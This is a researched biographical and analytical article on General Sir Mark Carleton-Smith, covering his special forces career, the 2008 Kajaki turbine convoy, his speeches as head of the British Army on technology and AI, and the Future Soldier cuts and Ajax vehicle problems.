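# General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith: career, and record as Chief of the General Staff, 2018–2022

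## From the Irish Guards to head of the Army: the official record

General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith is a retired British Army officer who served as Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the professional head of the Army, from June 2018 to June 2022. He began in the Irish Guards, an infantry regiment, and spent much of his career in special forces. He commanded 22 SAS, the regular regiment of the Special Air Service, and later commanded all UK special forces as Director Special Forces. In 2008 he commanded the British forces in Helmand, the province of southern Afghanistan where most British troops in the country were fighting.

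The CGS has less power than the title suggests. He has full command of everyone in the Army and answers for its morale, efficiency and readiness to fight. He chairs the executive committee of the Army Board and may take Army matters directly to the Defence Secretary or the Prime Minister. But he works under the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of all the armed forces, and plans the future Army within a strategy and budget that others set. He builds and looks after the force but does not run wars, and ministers and the Chief of the Defence Staff decide where to send it.

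### Posts and ranks

Carleton-Smith, the son of a major general, was born in February 1964 in Bielefeld, a British garrison town in West Germany. The government's biography, *General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith KCB CBE ADC Gen*, starts with his university cadetship in 1982, a scheme through which the Army sponsors a student's degree. He read politics and modern history at Durham and graduated in 1985.

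Sources disagree on when he became an officer. UK Defence Journal (2018) dates his commission to 1982, while Forces News' *First Day In Office For New Head Of The Army Mark Carleton-Smith* reports that he was commissioned from the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst in 1986. The London Gazette, where the British state publishes military commissions and promotions, dates the commission to 3 September 1982. He probably finished at Sandhurst and joined his battalion full-time in 1986.

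He served with the Irish Guards in London, Germany, Canada and South Armagh, the border district of Northern Ireland, during the Troubles. He went to the Gulf War in 1991 and led an SAS squadron in Bosnia later that decade. In 1999 he became chief of staff of 19 Mechanised Brigade, running its headquarters and turning the commander's intentions into orders, and went with the brigade to Kosovo. He served three tours there according to the government biography, but two according to Forces News. The table lists his posts from then on, with the date he reached each rank.

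| Years | Post | Rank, and date of promotion | In the government biography? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Chief of staff, 19 Mechanised Brigade | Major (September 1995) | Yes |
| 2001–02 | Military assistant to the Commander-in-Chief Land Forces | Lieutenant colonel (June 2001) | Yes |
| 2002–05 | Commanding officer, 22 SAS | Lieutenant colonel | No |
| 2005–06 | Deputy director, policy planning, Ministry of Defence | Colonel (June 2005) | Yes |
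| 2006–08 | Commander, 16 Air Assault Brigade; in 2008 also of British forces in Helmand | Brigadier (December 2006) | Yes |
| 2009–11 | Director, Army resources and plans, Ministry of Defence | Brigadier | Yes |
| 2012–15 | Director Special Forces | Major general (February 2012) | No |
| 2015–16 | Director of strategy, Army Headquarters | Major general | Yes |
| 2016–18 | Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Military Strategy and Operations) | Lieutenant general (April 2016) | Yes |
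| 2018–22 | Chief of the General Staff | General (June 2018) | Yes |

Both gaps in the government biography coincide with special forces commands. Forces News lists 2002–05 only as "regimental command" in Iraq and Afghanistan, without naming the regiment. British governments generally do not comment on special forces, which is enough to explain the gaps, but both posts are publicly known. PoliticsHome's *Former SAS commander announced as new head of the Army* mentions the first in its headline. CT Group, a consultancy that now employs him, advertises both posts, and its *General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith GCB CBE DL* describes him as the first Director Special Forces to become CGS. The official account therefore has nothing on 2012–15, the period that later drew allegations about his handling of evidence on SAS killings in Afghanistan, which went before a public inquiry.

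### Helmand and the Kajaki turbine

Carleton-Smith took 16 Air Assault Brigade, the Army's parachute and helicopter-borne formation, to Helmand in April 2008 for a six-month tour. Britain had about 8,000 troops there, stretched thin across a large province. The Guardian (2008) reported that 32 of his soldiers had died and 170 had been injured by the end of the tour. People remember the tour for an operation to deliver a piece of electrical machinery.

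In 1975 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) built a power station at the Kajaki dam in northern Helmand, with room for three turbines, and installed two. Both turbines decayed through the Soviet invasion, the civil war and Taliban rule. USAID began repairs in 2004 and planned to install the third turbine, but in 2006 insurgents cut the roads and the contractors had to leave. This history comes from *Afghanistan's Energy Sector* (2019), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR).

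In Operation Eagle's Summit, from 28 August to 2 September 2008, soldiers moved the new turbine more than 100 miles from Kandahar airfield through country that the Taliban largely held. The turbine was a Chinese machine of about 18.5 megawatts. The Ministry of Defence ruled out flying it in because of the weight of the parts and of the 60-ton crane needed to install them, according to The Independent's *UK troops complete giant turbine mission* (2008). Soldiers hid the turbine's seven sections, each weighing almost 30 tons, in shipping containers and carried them in a convoy of 100 vehicles.

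The plan depended on keeping the convoy off the obvious roads. Aircraft spent more than 160 hours over the area beforehand, studying routes and breaking up groups of insurgents, according to Bottemiller's account for the US Air Force, *Airpower integral to Kajaki Dam turbine delivery*. British and American special forces reportedly landed ahead of the column to deal with Taliban strongholds. American infantry guarded an early stretch, then handed over to Carleton-Smith's task force, which led the convoy the rest of the way, according to Medina (2008). Engineers built and strengthened the track as the lorries moved along it. Meanwhile, Danish troops drove a similar-looking convoy up a route to the west. Carleton-Smith told Reuters, in an interview carried by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, that by the time the Taliban understood the trick, they had no time left to stop the real column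 on the eastern side.

Deception could not help on the last four and a half miles, because only one road led to the dam and the Taliban had mined it. Judd (2008), in *Operation Eagle's Summit*, watched the fighting there for The Independent. While the convoy was still crossing the desert, 388 Afghan soldiers and 42 British mentors advanced on foot behind mortars, artillery, rockets and air strikes, against up to 200 Taliban. On the third day they took the two main enemy positions with little resistance, though the Taliban fired on them from a few hundred metres further back. Commanders paused to seek a ceasefire through local elders. When the fighting resumed, the Parachute Regiment cleared the final section. Soldiers had found 11 roadside bombs in one small area the night before the lorries were due.

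Judd put the force for the operation at 4,000, while Reuters put it at nearly 5,000. Judd reported no coalition deaths and four injured soldiers, only one of them hit by enemy fire. Estimates of Taliban losses are guesswork. The British Army estimated 100 dead and wounded, and press reports gave figures as high as 250 killed. Bottemiller's figure of more than 200 is not independent, because he took it from the press.

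The operation succeeded in delivering the turbine. Carleton-Smith also claimed that the Taliban had suffered a strategic defeat, but conceded in the same interview that they would probably reoccupy the ground immediately. He did not have enough troops to hold it. Judd saw the withdrawal begin on the afternoon after the turbine arrived.

That concession mattered more than the convoy. Dawn's *Afghan turbine offers hope, hurdles* (2008) reported that British military engineers thought it would be at least two years before the turbine could supply power, while the American engineer overseeing the plant hoped to have all three turbines running by July 2009. But in October 2009, insurgents drove out USAID's contractor before it had installed the new turbine. USAID's own evaluation also faulted the contractor for poor supervision and outdated methods. In January 2013, the parts were still in storage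 beside the dam. In July 2016, USAID was promising installation by September, according to SIGAR (2016).

The turbine did go in. By June 2018 the dam was producing about 41 megawatts on average, against 15 in 2004, though the lines needed to carry the power south were unfinished at the end of that year. SIGAR put American spending on the dam and its network at about $775 million, of which more than $256 million went on diesel power to cover the shortage in the meantime. (The same audit dates the British delivery to October 2007, which is a mistake: every report from the time has September 2008.)

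The operation went to great lengths for a turbine that nobody could soon switch on. *Eagle's Summit Revisited*, Arjomand's study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, argues that the warning signs were widely known and that the operation went ahead "because it served the particular interests of the organisations that championed it". For USAID, the turbine was a discrete job that its specialists knew how to do. Both USAID and the British military also saw a chance to impress the US Department of Defense. The extra electricity would have met only a small part of the demand from southern cities. The turbine's years in storage support the study's point about the warnings, but the motives are harder to prove. The operation had been planned for two years, so the idea predated Carleton-Smith's command in Helmand. He was responsible for its execution and for the talk of strategic defeat, which was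 no longer credible after the contractor fled a year later.

### The interviews of 2008

Carleton-Smith spoke to the press several times during the tour, and his account of the war grew more sober over time. In June he told The Daily Telegraph that the Taliban were "much weaker", short of weapons and divided. He judged the insurgency "a failure at the moment" and said, "We have reached the tipping point." Oneindia's *Brit commander in Afghan province says Taliban 'on the brink of defeat'* (2008) relayed the interview under a headline stronger than anything it quoted him as saying. As evidence he cited mostly attrition, including an estimated 7,000 Taliban dead in two years, the killing of a senior commander, Mullah Dadullah, and strikes by Reaper drones and guided rockets.

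Twenty British soldiers died in Helmand between June and the beginning of September. In the Reuters interview after the turbine arrived, Carleton-Smith described what he had earlier called the tipping point as "the end of the beginning". He said Britain now had a strategy "that looks as though it may work" and should expect to spend another three to five years containing the Taliban. Law and political stability would take decades, he said.

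In early October, as he was leaving, he told The Sunday Times, "We're not going to win this war." He said the aim was to reduce the insurgency to a level the Afghan army could manage, and that foreign troops might well leave while some rural fighting continued. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that if the Taliban would discuss a political settlement, that was how insurgencies of this kind ended, and it "shouldn't make people uncomfortable". He told The Times that military victory was "neither feasible nor supportable", a remark quoted in CounterVortex's *Afghanistan*, and asked for enough troops to contain the insurgency.

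The June and October interviews contradict each other less than their headlines do. In both, Carleton-Smith said the Taliban had taken a beating that year, and in October he still claimed to have "taken the sting out of" them for 2008. But by October he no longer suggested that the beating would be decisive.

The Afghan defence minister, Abdul Rahim Wardak, called Carleton-Smith's remarks disappointing and insisted that the insurgents had to be defeated. On 6 October the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, said there was "no reason to be defeatist". RFE/RL (2008) reported this as a rebuke to Carleton-Smith and the British ambassador in Kabul, though the sentence it quoted from Gates names neither man. Gates also agreed that part of the solution was reconciliation with Taliban who would work with the Afghan government, which the BBC's *US renounces Afghan 'defeatism'* described as an endorsement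 of the brigadier's view. The UN envoy, Kai Eide, and the spokesman for the NATO-led force both said that there was no purely military way out. Three days later the most senior American officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, warned of a "downward spiral".

So the quarrel with Washington was mainly about tone, at a time when the Americans were pressing reluctant allies for more soldiers. The more serious objection to Carleton-Smith's position came from the Taliban, whose spokesmen refused any talks while foreign troops remained. He was also too hopeful in expecting the Afghan army to cope with what was left of the insurgency. In August 2021, while he was head of the British Army, the Afghan army collapsed and the Taliban took Kabul.

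### Whitehall, 2009–2018

After Helmand he worked on the Army's finances and plans at the Ministry of Defence, then spent three years as Director Special Forces and one as director of strategy at Army Headquarters. In April 2016 he became Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military strategy and operations. The post is in the central staff, which serves all three services, and CT Group describes it as responsible for all British military operations worldwide.

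The largest of these was the campaign against Islamic State, or Daesh, in Iraq and Syria, where Britain belonged to an American-led coalition that bombed the group and trained the local forces fighting it. Mosul and Raqqa, the group's main cities, were recaptured during his two years in the post. He also helped with relief for British Overseas Territories after Hurricane Irma in 2017 and with military aid to snowbound parts of Britain early in 2018. In the government's announcement of 9 May 2018, *Lieutenant General Mark Carleton-Smith appointed new Chief of the General Staff* (2018), the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, credited him with "a leading role" in all three. The announcement is congratulatory and does not identify any decision as his. A month later he took over as CGS from General Sir Nick Carter, who became Chief of the Defence Staff.

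### Honours, and work since 2022

| Honour | Date | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the Order of the British Empire (MBE) | New Year Honours, 2000 | Kosovo |
| Queen's Commendation for Valuable Service | November 2000 | Kosovo |
| Officer of the same order (OBE) | April 2004 | Came during his command of 22 SAS, after service in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Commander of the same order (CBE) | March 2009 | Afghanistan |
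| Knight Commander of the Order of the Bath (KCB) | New Year Honours, 2019 | Senior service; he was then CGS |
| Knight Grand Cross of the Order of the Bath (GCB) | Birthday Honours, 2023 | Senior service; a year after he left the post |
| Legion of Merit, grade of Officer (United States) | Undated in the list of his medals | No operation given |

The London Gazette published the British awards. A higher rank in an order replaces the lower one, so of the honours in the table, only the GCB and CBE still appear after his name.

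Since leaving the Army he has been a senior adviser to CT Group and a non-executive director of SafeLane Global, a commercial mine-clearing company, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Gen. (R) Sir Mark Carleton-Smith*. He sits on the advisory bodies of the forum and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, chairs a charitable trust, and has held the ceremonial office of deputy lieutenant of Herefordshire since 2023.

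CT Group also calls him the longest-serving Army chief since the Second World War. The list of office holders supports this, by two days. He served from 11 June 2018 to 13 June 2022, while Sir William Slim served exactly four years, from 1 November 1948 to 1 November 1952. Alan Brooke served about six months longer than either, until June 1946, but he had taken the job in 1941.

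## What he argued as head of the Army: threats, technology and artificial intelligence

For four years Carleton-Smith gave audiences much the same message: Russia and other rival states had become more dangerous than terrorists, technology was changing war quickly, and the Army was adapting too slowly. But he became willing to stake more on technology. In 2018 he asked whether it might one day matter more than ground, and by 2021 he was describing the Army's reorganisation as a "significant bet on Tech".

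His speeches show what he wanted the Army to become and what he chose to stress, but not whether the Army changed as he wanted. He was speaking to people whose help he needed, including ministers and arms companies, so the speeches are partly salesmanship.

### From questions to a warning, 2018–2019

He gave his first speech as CGS on 20 June 2018, nine days into the job, at the Land Warfare Conference of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Jones (2018), a student who attended and wrote up the speech for UK Defence Journal, reported that he called Russia a state "in revisionist mode", with a growing arsenal of long-range precision weapons to back its intentions. Carleton-Smith rejected the belief that Britain faced no imminent threat and said that the defence budget "should be in direct proportion to the threat". Jones thought this might imply spending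 5% of GDP, as in the 1980s, but quoted no figure from the general.

On technology he mostly asked questions. He wanted to know how the Army could exploit autonomy, robotics and artificial intelligence, and he asked, "Might technology eventually trump terrain?" That is an important question for an army because soldiers have always used hills, woods and buildings to hide and to make up for smaller numbers. He also said he had long wondered whether Britain had already suffered its "cyber 9/11" without knowing it, which made the headline of Forces News' *British Army Chief Reflects On Whether 'Cyber 9/11' Has Already Happened*. This remark was weaker. He named no incident, and a break-in that nobody has noticed is closer to espionage than to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which changed policy because everybody saw them.

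That November he told The Daily Telegraph that Russia "indisputably represents a far greater threat to our national security" than al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2018) repeated the judgement. Britain had blamed Russia earlier that year for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, but the judgement was still striking from a general who had spent much of his career fighting insurgents and terrorists. In March 2019 he told the US Army's staff college in Kansas that terrorism might come to look like "a minor cause" beside the threat from states. *Top British general delivers annual Kermit Roosevelt Lecture at CGSC* (Sarles, 2019) also reported him saying that armies had to keep arguing for land power against people who talked up cyber.

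Carleton-Smith opened RUSI's Land Warfare Conference on 4–5 June 2019 (Watling and Reynolds, *Land Warfare Conference*) by warning that the rules of warfare were changing and that Britain risked "a position of dominant irrelevance". He seems to have meant that Britain could be very good at a kind of war its opponents had stopped fighting. *Fears British forces risk becoming IRRELEVANT*, in the Daily Express, quotes him as saying that "the main threat is not missiles and tanks". He said the main threat was the "weaponisation of globalisation", by which he meant hostile states exploiting the free movement of goods, people, data and ideas. He called peace and war "artificial and binary" labels for a contest that never stopped. He therefore argued that the Army should concentrate on "how to fight, not what to fight with".

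Wavell Room's *RUSI LWC 2019* (2019), a review of the conference by a volunteer-run forum for military debate, accepted the general argument but said that the Army had to think about both. It also noted that the Defence Secretary, Penny Mordaunt, had used the same conference to stress investment in the Army's warfighting division, the large formation meant for fighting another state's army. Forces News' *British Military Risks 'Irrelevance' In Future Warfare, Army Chief Says* noted that a government spending review was coming and suggested that fighting with information might also make the Army cheaper.

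The forum was probably right that disinformation and cyber attack were the likelier threats to Britain itself, which had no hostile army on its borders. But the British Army also exists to help defend NATO allies that border Russia, and in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine with missiles and tanks.

### "Boots and bots", 2020

In September 2020, while the government was still working on the Integrated Review, Carleton-Smith briefed reporters on the kind of army he wanted. Army Technology reported him as saying that it would combine "boots and bots" and also "proxies and pixels". He talked much more about machinery than he had in his RUSI speeches.

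Armoured vehicles would become "motherships", each with a crew commanding a team of robots from behind armour. Swarms of drones would look for targets, and artillery with a longer range than any the Army had used before would fire on them. He said this would create "a new form of combat mass", meaning that machines would supply some of the numbers that soldiers and crewed vehicles had supplied in the past.

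He also said that the first robotic vehicles would reach the 2nd Battalion of the Parachute Regiment and the School of Infantry that same month, and that teams of humans and machines would be "common place" by 2025. He admitted that the existing system for getting new technology to soldiers was "simply not good enough". To fix this, he wanted to try out prototypes during training and on current operations.

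Much of the rest concerned what soldiers call the grey zone, where states harm each other without open war. He wanted more special operations, intelligence work and cyber capability, and small British presences abroad that he called "lily pads". But he also said, as he had not in the 2019 speech, that the Army had to be "ready to fight and win" a conventional war, which "cannot be ruled out", as quoted in Forces News' *Army Promised 'Unrelenting Transformation' In Vision For Future*.

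Carleton-Smith did not argue that robots and cyber operations had made heavy fighting obsolete. But an army preparing for both kinds of conflict has to pay for both, and he did not tell reporters what he would give up, saying he did not want to "prejudge" the review. He did promise that the plan would help British industry as well as the Army, apparently to strengthen his case for funding.

### The bet on technology, 2021

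The Integrated Review of March 2021 gave him much of the modernisation he wanted but also cut the Army by nearly 10,000 soldiers. In June he told RUSI that the result would be a "harder, sharper, more dangerous Army". He said the change "from hardware to software" would be even more significant than the Army's move from horses to engines in the 1930s and 1940s, according to Forces News' *Chief Of General Staff Promises A 'More Dangerous Army'*.

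He made the case at greatest length that September in a speech at DSEI, a large arms fair in London, published as *Chief of the General Staff*. He cited a 1937 War Office memorandum recording the then Army chief's view that this was "a most unfortunate moment to disturb" an organisation with valuable traditions, and said that blitzkrieg therefore "came as rather a shock".

That account oversimplifies the history. The British force that went to France in 1939 had replaced almost all its horses with motor vehicles, while most German divisions still depended on horses. Germany's advantage in 1940 came largely from massing its tanks and coordinating them with aircraft. The episode supports his 2019 advice about how to fight more than it supports relying on equipment.

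He then announced the Army's "Midway Moment". At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Japanese and American carriers fought with aircraft and, he said, the fleets never came within 100 miles of each other. He thought land warfare was going the same way and that small wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh already showed it, though he gave no details of the fighting in any of them. He concluded from these wars that the Army should invest first in the "Deep Battle", which means finding and striking an enemy far behind the front line. He also wanted it to adapt to better sensors, longer-range weapons, data networks and "remote and autonomous systems".

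At the arms fair, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine, he closed by asking his listeners what it would mean if they were "the 21st century pre-war generation" rather than the post-war one they assumed they were. He had asked a City of London audience the same question that June, in his *Lord Mayor's Defence and Security Speech* (2021).

His successor, General Sir Patrick Sanders, took up both lines. Two weeks after becoming CGS in June 2022, he declared in a speech, "This is our 1937 moment". UnHerd's *Top general* (2022) covered the speech under the words "Get this man some more tanks". At DSEI in 2023 he recalled Carleton-Smith's question and answered that "we are now that pre-war generation", as the British Army's *Army chief sets out plan for next generation of war fighters* quotes him.

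Carleton-Smith deserves credit for keeping Russia in view when others were focused elsewhere, but he had asked a question and had not forecast an invasion. In the June 2021 speech he named Russia as one of three possible confrontations, alongside Iran and China, and called for "a more principled and structured relationship" with Moscow. He used 1937 to warn against clinging to old equipment and habits, while Sanders used it to argue that a large land war was close and the Army had to be ready for it.

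### How well the argument has lasted

At DSEI, Carleton-Smith argued that sensors were spreading so widely that the battlefield was becoming "effectively one giant sensor", and an army could no longer count on hiding. Weapons were also gaining range and accuracy, so anything the sensors found was in danger. He concluded that an army would gain more from networks, long-range fire and uncrewed machines than from numbers alone. He worded this conclusion carefully, saying that the premium was "not just on mass, but on a new definition of critical mass".

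The war in Ukraine has borne out what he said about sensors. *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'* (Harding, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former military chief described the front in those terms, with drones dominating a strip 30 km deep. But technology has not trumped terrain. Both armies have gone back to trenches because they still protect soldiers.

He was right about range and precision too. Drones have become the biggest killer on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. Major General Charles Collins, the Assistant Chief of the General Staff, later named long-range fires, air defence, uncrewed aircraft and electronic warfare among the British Army's deficiencies. Carleton-Smith had asked for several of these in 2021. Shephard Media's *Senior UK general says Ukraine war lessons should reshape defence priorities*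 reported that Collins blamed the deficiencies on years of concentrating on terrorists and insurgents.

The comparison with Midway has held up less well. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in a single day, turning the war in the Pacific. In Ukraine, accurate weapons have made it harder for either side to advance. In September 2025 the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, said that the war's innovations had not yet produced a way to break the deadlock, according to Army Technology's *DSEI 2025 Ukraine Russia conflict has changed war irrevocably* (2025). Long-range attacks could decide Midway because the fleets had no ground to hold, but in a land war somebody eventually has to occupy the place being fought over.

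The last step, about numbers, has the same problem. Collins concluded from Ukraine that wars still need troops on the ground. Nagorno-Karabakh, one of Carleton-Smith's own examples, supports that conclusion. In 2020 Azerbaijan's drones destroyed Armenian tanks, guns and air defences, but Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight their way into the hill town of Shusha before Armenia accepted terms. Ukraine has used drones to make up for artillery and infantry it lacked, so machines can replace some soldiers, but War on the Rocks argued that the drones had yielded only stalemate and attrition.

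Carleton-Smith's deputy, Lieutenant General Christopher Tickell, had warned of the danger in a speech at the same arms fair, *The Integrated Review and the Bet on Tech* (Tickell, 2021). Technology might let the Army "buy out physical numbers", he said, but if the benefits did not arrive, the force would "just become smaller and less capable". He also said that human-machine teams begin to falter when an enemy disrupts the radio spectrum. This is a serious problem for the mothership, whose crew can command its robots only while the radio link holds. Carleton-Smith's DSEI speech mentioned neither risk.

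British generals disagree about how far the war in Ukraine settles these questions. A House of Lords committee heard repeatedly about the importance of mass during a 2024 inquiry. But General Sir Nick Carter, Carleton-Smith's predecessor as CGS, warned it about "learning too many lessons too quickly", according to a UK Parliament transcript. UK Defence Journal's *UK cautions against over learning Ukraine lessons* reports that General Sir Richard Barrons, a lead author of the government's later Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that NATO "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war". He may be right, since NATO has far stronger air forces than Ukraine, but it would be rash to plan a small army on the assumption that its next war will be short.

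The 2020 idea that machines could themselves provide mass has lasted best. General Sir Roly Walker, who became CGS in 2024, has told industry that no crewed vehicle should deploy without uncrewed ones. He wants a fifth of the Army's fighting power to come from crewed heavy equipment such as tanks, 40% from "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) and 40% from high-volume firepower, according to Forces News' *Armies decide wars outcomes*. His plan resembles the earlier idea of a mothership and its robots, but puts much more weight on low cost and volume. Ed Stringer, a retired air marshal and former director of operations at the Ministry of Defence, made a harsher comparison in Forces News' *Ukraine did in a year what UK should have already done*. He said Ukraine had done in a year what Britain had planned five years earlier, which, if he is right, suggests that Britain's problem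 was carrying out its plans more than a lack of ideas.

### Artificial intelligence

Carleton-Smith often mentioned AI but barely explained it. In 2018 he was interested in its "emerging opportunities". In 2019 he suggested that the use of software and AI, rather than the volume of hardware, might now distinguish one army from another. The same year, when the government put £66 million into speeding up military robotics, he said that robotic and autonomous systems would improve the Army's "lethality, survivability and competitive advantage", DIGIT reported.

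At DSEI in 2021 he mentioned AI by name once, listing it with encryption, sensors and quantum mechanics as things that "transform warfare". He did not say which military decisions AI should make or help with, how soldiers would check its output, or what would happen when it was wrong. The former Foreign Secretary Lord Hague went further at the 2018 RUSI conference, saying that leading in AI in the 2040s would matter as much as leading with the atomic bomb once had.

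Carleton-Smith came closest to discussing governance in his City of London speech of June 2021. He described a "Technological Arms Race" in which China was placing ever more emphasis on AI and private companies held much of the power. He found it hard to imagine "some digital World Health Organisation" emerging to set rules on cyber security and arms control. Until somebody set such rules, he said, this was "a digital Wild West", and it would be a mistake for Britain to come to depend on other people's technology.

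He was right that no such body existed, but he treated its absence as a reason to compete and did not suggest that Britain try to negotiate limits. An arms race has dangers besides losing it, including the temptation to field systems before they are properly tested. This was a practical question for his Army as well as a diplomatic one, because he had told reporters in 2020 that he wanted prototypes in use during current operations.

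There appears to be no public statement by him, in office or since, on human control of weapons or the risks of AI itself.

Tickell again covered what his chief left out. He told DSEI that the Army's approach was to keep a "human-in-the loop", with a person involved in the decision. He gave legal and ethical reasons, and also argued that headquarters staff had to be able to carry on by hand if their software failed or an enemy cut it off. "That which can be programmed can be exploited", he said, warning that an adversary could "poison" an AI system's data to steer a commander away from a good plan or into a trap. The Army's leadership therefore knew about these risks in 2021, and Carleton-Smith's silence on them does not show that he disagreed with his deputy.

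The government's position is less restrictive than Tickell's phrase suggests. In 2023, after Carleton-Smith had retired, a questioner asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. Cartlidge did not commit to that. He said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but would not rule out AI within weapon systems, Forces News reported. The government required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

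## What the Army did under him, and what has come of it

### A smaller Army

The government paid for part of the new equipment by planning for fewer soldiers. In March 2021, with the Integrated Review, ministers lowered the planned strength of the regular Army from 82,000 trained soldiers to 72,500. Future Soldier, which the Army published that November, raised this to 73,000, with 30,000 reservists. More than half of the lost posts were already empty, because the Army had missed its recruiting targets for years and had only about 76,500 trained regulars when ministers announced the cut. The usual description, a cut of nearly 10,000, therefore exaggerates how many soldiers went.

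| | Before | Planned under the review and Future Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained regular soldiers | 82,000 planned, about 76,500 serving | 73,000 |
| Tanks | 227 Challenger 2 | 148 Challenger 3 |
| Warrior infantry fighting vehicles | Upgrade in progress | Upgrade cancelled |
| Ranger battalions | None | Four |

The plan reorganised the fighting force around brigade combat teams, which have their own artillery, drones, engineers and supply units, so they need less support from the division above them. According to the British Army's *Army of the Future*, this would produce a modernised division by 2030, with more of its units designed to find and attack an enemy at long range. One brigade would pair Ajax reconnaissance vehicles with artillery for that purpose, applying Carleton-Smith's idea of "Deep Battle" to the Army's structure.

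Two other formations came out of his interest in the grey zone. The Army Special Operations Brigade took charge of the four Ranger battalions, each of about 250 soldiers, who train foreign forces and may fight alongside them. The Army drew the first Rangers from four infantry battalions that already specialised in training foreign troops. A separate Security Force Assistance Brigade trains partner forces but does not fight alongside them. From the summer of 2022 it led Britain's training of Ukrainian recruits, a programme that has since trained more than 50,000 people. No other part of Future Soldier proved useful so quickly, although the planners had small missions abroad in mind for it.

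The argument for the smaller force was that soldiers with old weapons would mostly be targets. Ministers promised £41.3 billion for Army equipment over ten years, £8.6 billion more than in earlier plans. But the savings on soldiers would come early, while the equipment would come late, if at all. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Obsolescent and outgunned* (2021), published eight days before the cut, gave reasons to doubt that the equipment would come. MPs warned that soldiers sent to fight Russia would go in vehicles mostly at least 30 years old, with too little air defence, against superior artillery and missiles. They blamed years of indecision and bad management in buying armoured vehicles.

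The invasion of Ukraine strengthened the case against the cut. Sanders told RUSI in June 2022 that it would be perverse for the head of the Army to argue for shrinking it during a land war in Europe. Defenders of the smaller force reply that Britain would fight beside allies with larger armies, and that scarce money is better spent on ammunition and air defence than on extra battalions. The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 kept the reduced target of 73,000 for the time being, with an ambition of 76,000 in the next Parliament. At the time of the review the Army had only about 71,000 trained regulars, so a higher target would be of little use unless it could fill its existing posts.

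Whether the cut was a mistake therefore depends largely on whether the equipment arrived, and in artillery the Army ended up with fewer guns. Britain gave its AS90 self-propelled guns to Ukraine and bought only 14 Swedish Archer guns to fill the gap. The gift was defensible, but it left little artillery for an army that had organised itself around long-range strikes.

### Tanks and troop carriers

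Under the plan, the Army would have better tanks but about a third fewer. In May 2021 the Ministry of Defence signed an £800 million contract to rebuild 148 Challenger 2 tanks as Challenger 3s, with a new turret and a gun that fires the same ammunition as most NATO tanks. The Army expected the first to be ready for service in 2027.

Britain helped to start the project to build Boxer, an eight-wheeled armoured troop carrier, in the 1990s, left it in 2003 and rejoined in 2018. It ordered about 500 vehicles in 2019 and another 100 in 2022. In a paper on the UK Parliament website, defence officials cited Boxer as proof that procurement reforms had saved time. Returning to a finished design was quicker than developing a new one, but the Army could have had Boxer years earlier if Britain had stayed in the project.

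The awkward decision in the 2021 plan was to cancel the upgrade of Warrior, the tracked vehicle that carries infantry into battle beside the tanks, after the ministry had spent more than £400 million on it. The plan left Boxer to do much of Warrior's job. Warrior has a turret with a cannon, while most British Boxers carry a machine gun, so the infantry lose firepower. The defence minister Luke Pollard has since ruled out keeping Warrior beyond 2027, UK Defence Journal reported.

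### Ajax

Ajax mattered most to Carleton-Smith's argument, because an army that plans to strike deep needs a way to find targets. It is a family of tracked vehicles in six versions, built around digital sensors and communications. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence chose General Dynamics to design Ajax, and in 2014 it chose the company to manufacture 589 of the vehicles. Carleton-Smith inherited both contracts and a promise that the first unit would be ready in July 2020.

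The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) recorded that the ministry had paid £3.167 billion and received 26 vehicles. Gareth Davies, the office's head, called the approach of both ministry and manufacturer "flawed from the start". In June 2022, as Carleton-Smith was leaving, the Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the ministry still did not know whether it could fix the noise and vibration that had injured trial crews. The National's *British MoD told to fix or fail flawed Ajax vehicle project* (2022) noted that the programme had not yet delivered a vehicle the Army could deploy. By March 2022, according to UK Defence Journal's *22 critical Ajax armoured vehicle issues remain unresolved*, engineers had lifted five of 27 restrictions on how soldiers could use it.

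It is easier than usual to judge how much of this was the CGS's doing, because the Defence Secretary asked Clive Sheldon, a barrister, to find out why bad news had been passed on so slowly. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) identified people by their posts and concentrated on late 2018 to mid-2021, and Carleton-Smith was CGS for all of that period.

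Ajax crews complained of vibration in December 2019, while rehearsing for trials. The major general responsible for those trials heard in May or June 2020 that soldiers had "tingly feet", but learned only that autumn that crews had reported injuries. Some of the project team had dismissed the crews' accounts as "anecdotal". In June 2021 the lieutenant colonel running the trials listed 167 incidents of pain, harm or injury over the previous year and told his superiors that he would no longer accept the risk. The ministry stopped all use of the vehicles on 25 June.

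The programme's senior responsible owner, the officer in charge of all of it, was personally accountable to the CGS. Sheldon found nothing blocking communication between this officer, the deputy CGS and Carleton-Smith, but the information the officer passed on was a problem. By September 2019 the programme's director put the chance of meeting the July 2020 date at 10%, while official reports to the ministry still called it "achievable". Carleton-Smith had another source of information, because he received copies of letters between the heads of the ministry's equipment agency and General Dynamics in January and March 2020. The senior responsible owner did not receive them. Carleton-Smith dealt with the manufacturer directly in the days after the trials stopped.

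He had little power over the contract. The equipment agency decided what to pay General Dynamics, and its head of land equipment wrote in 2020 that he was "not seeking any 'concurrence' from HQ Army". The deputy CGS told Sheldon that the programme owner's means of influence were "unbelievably limited".

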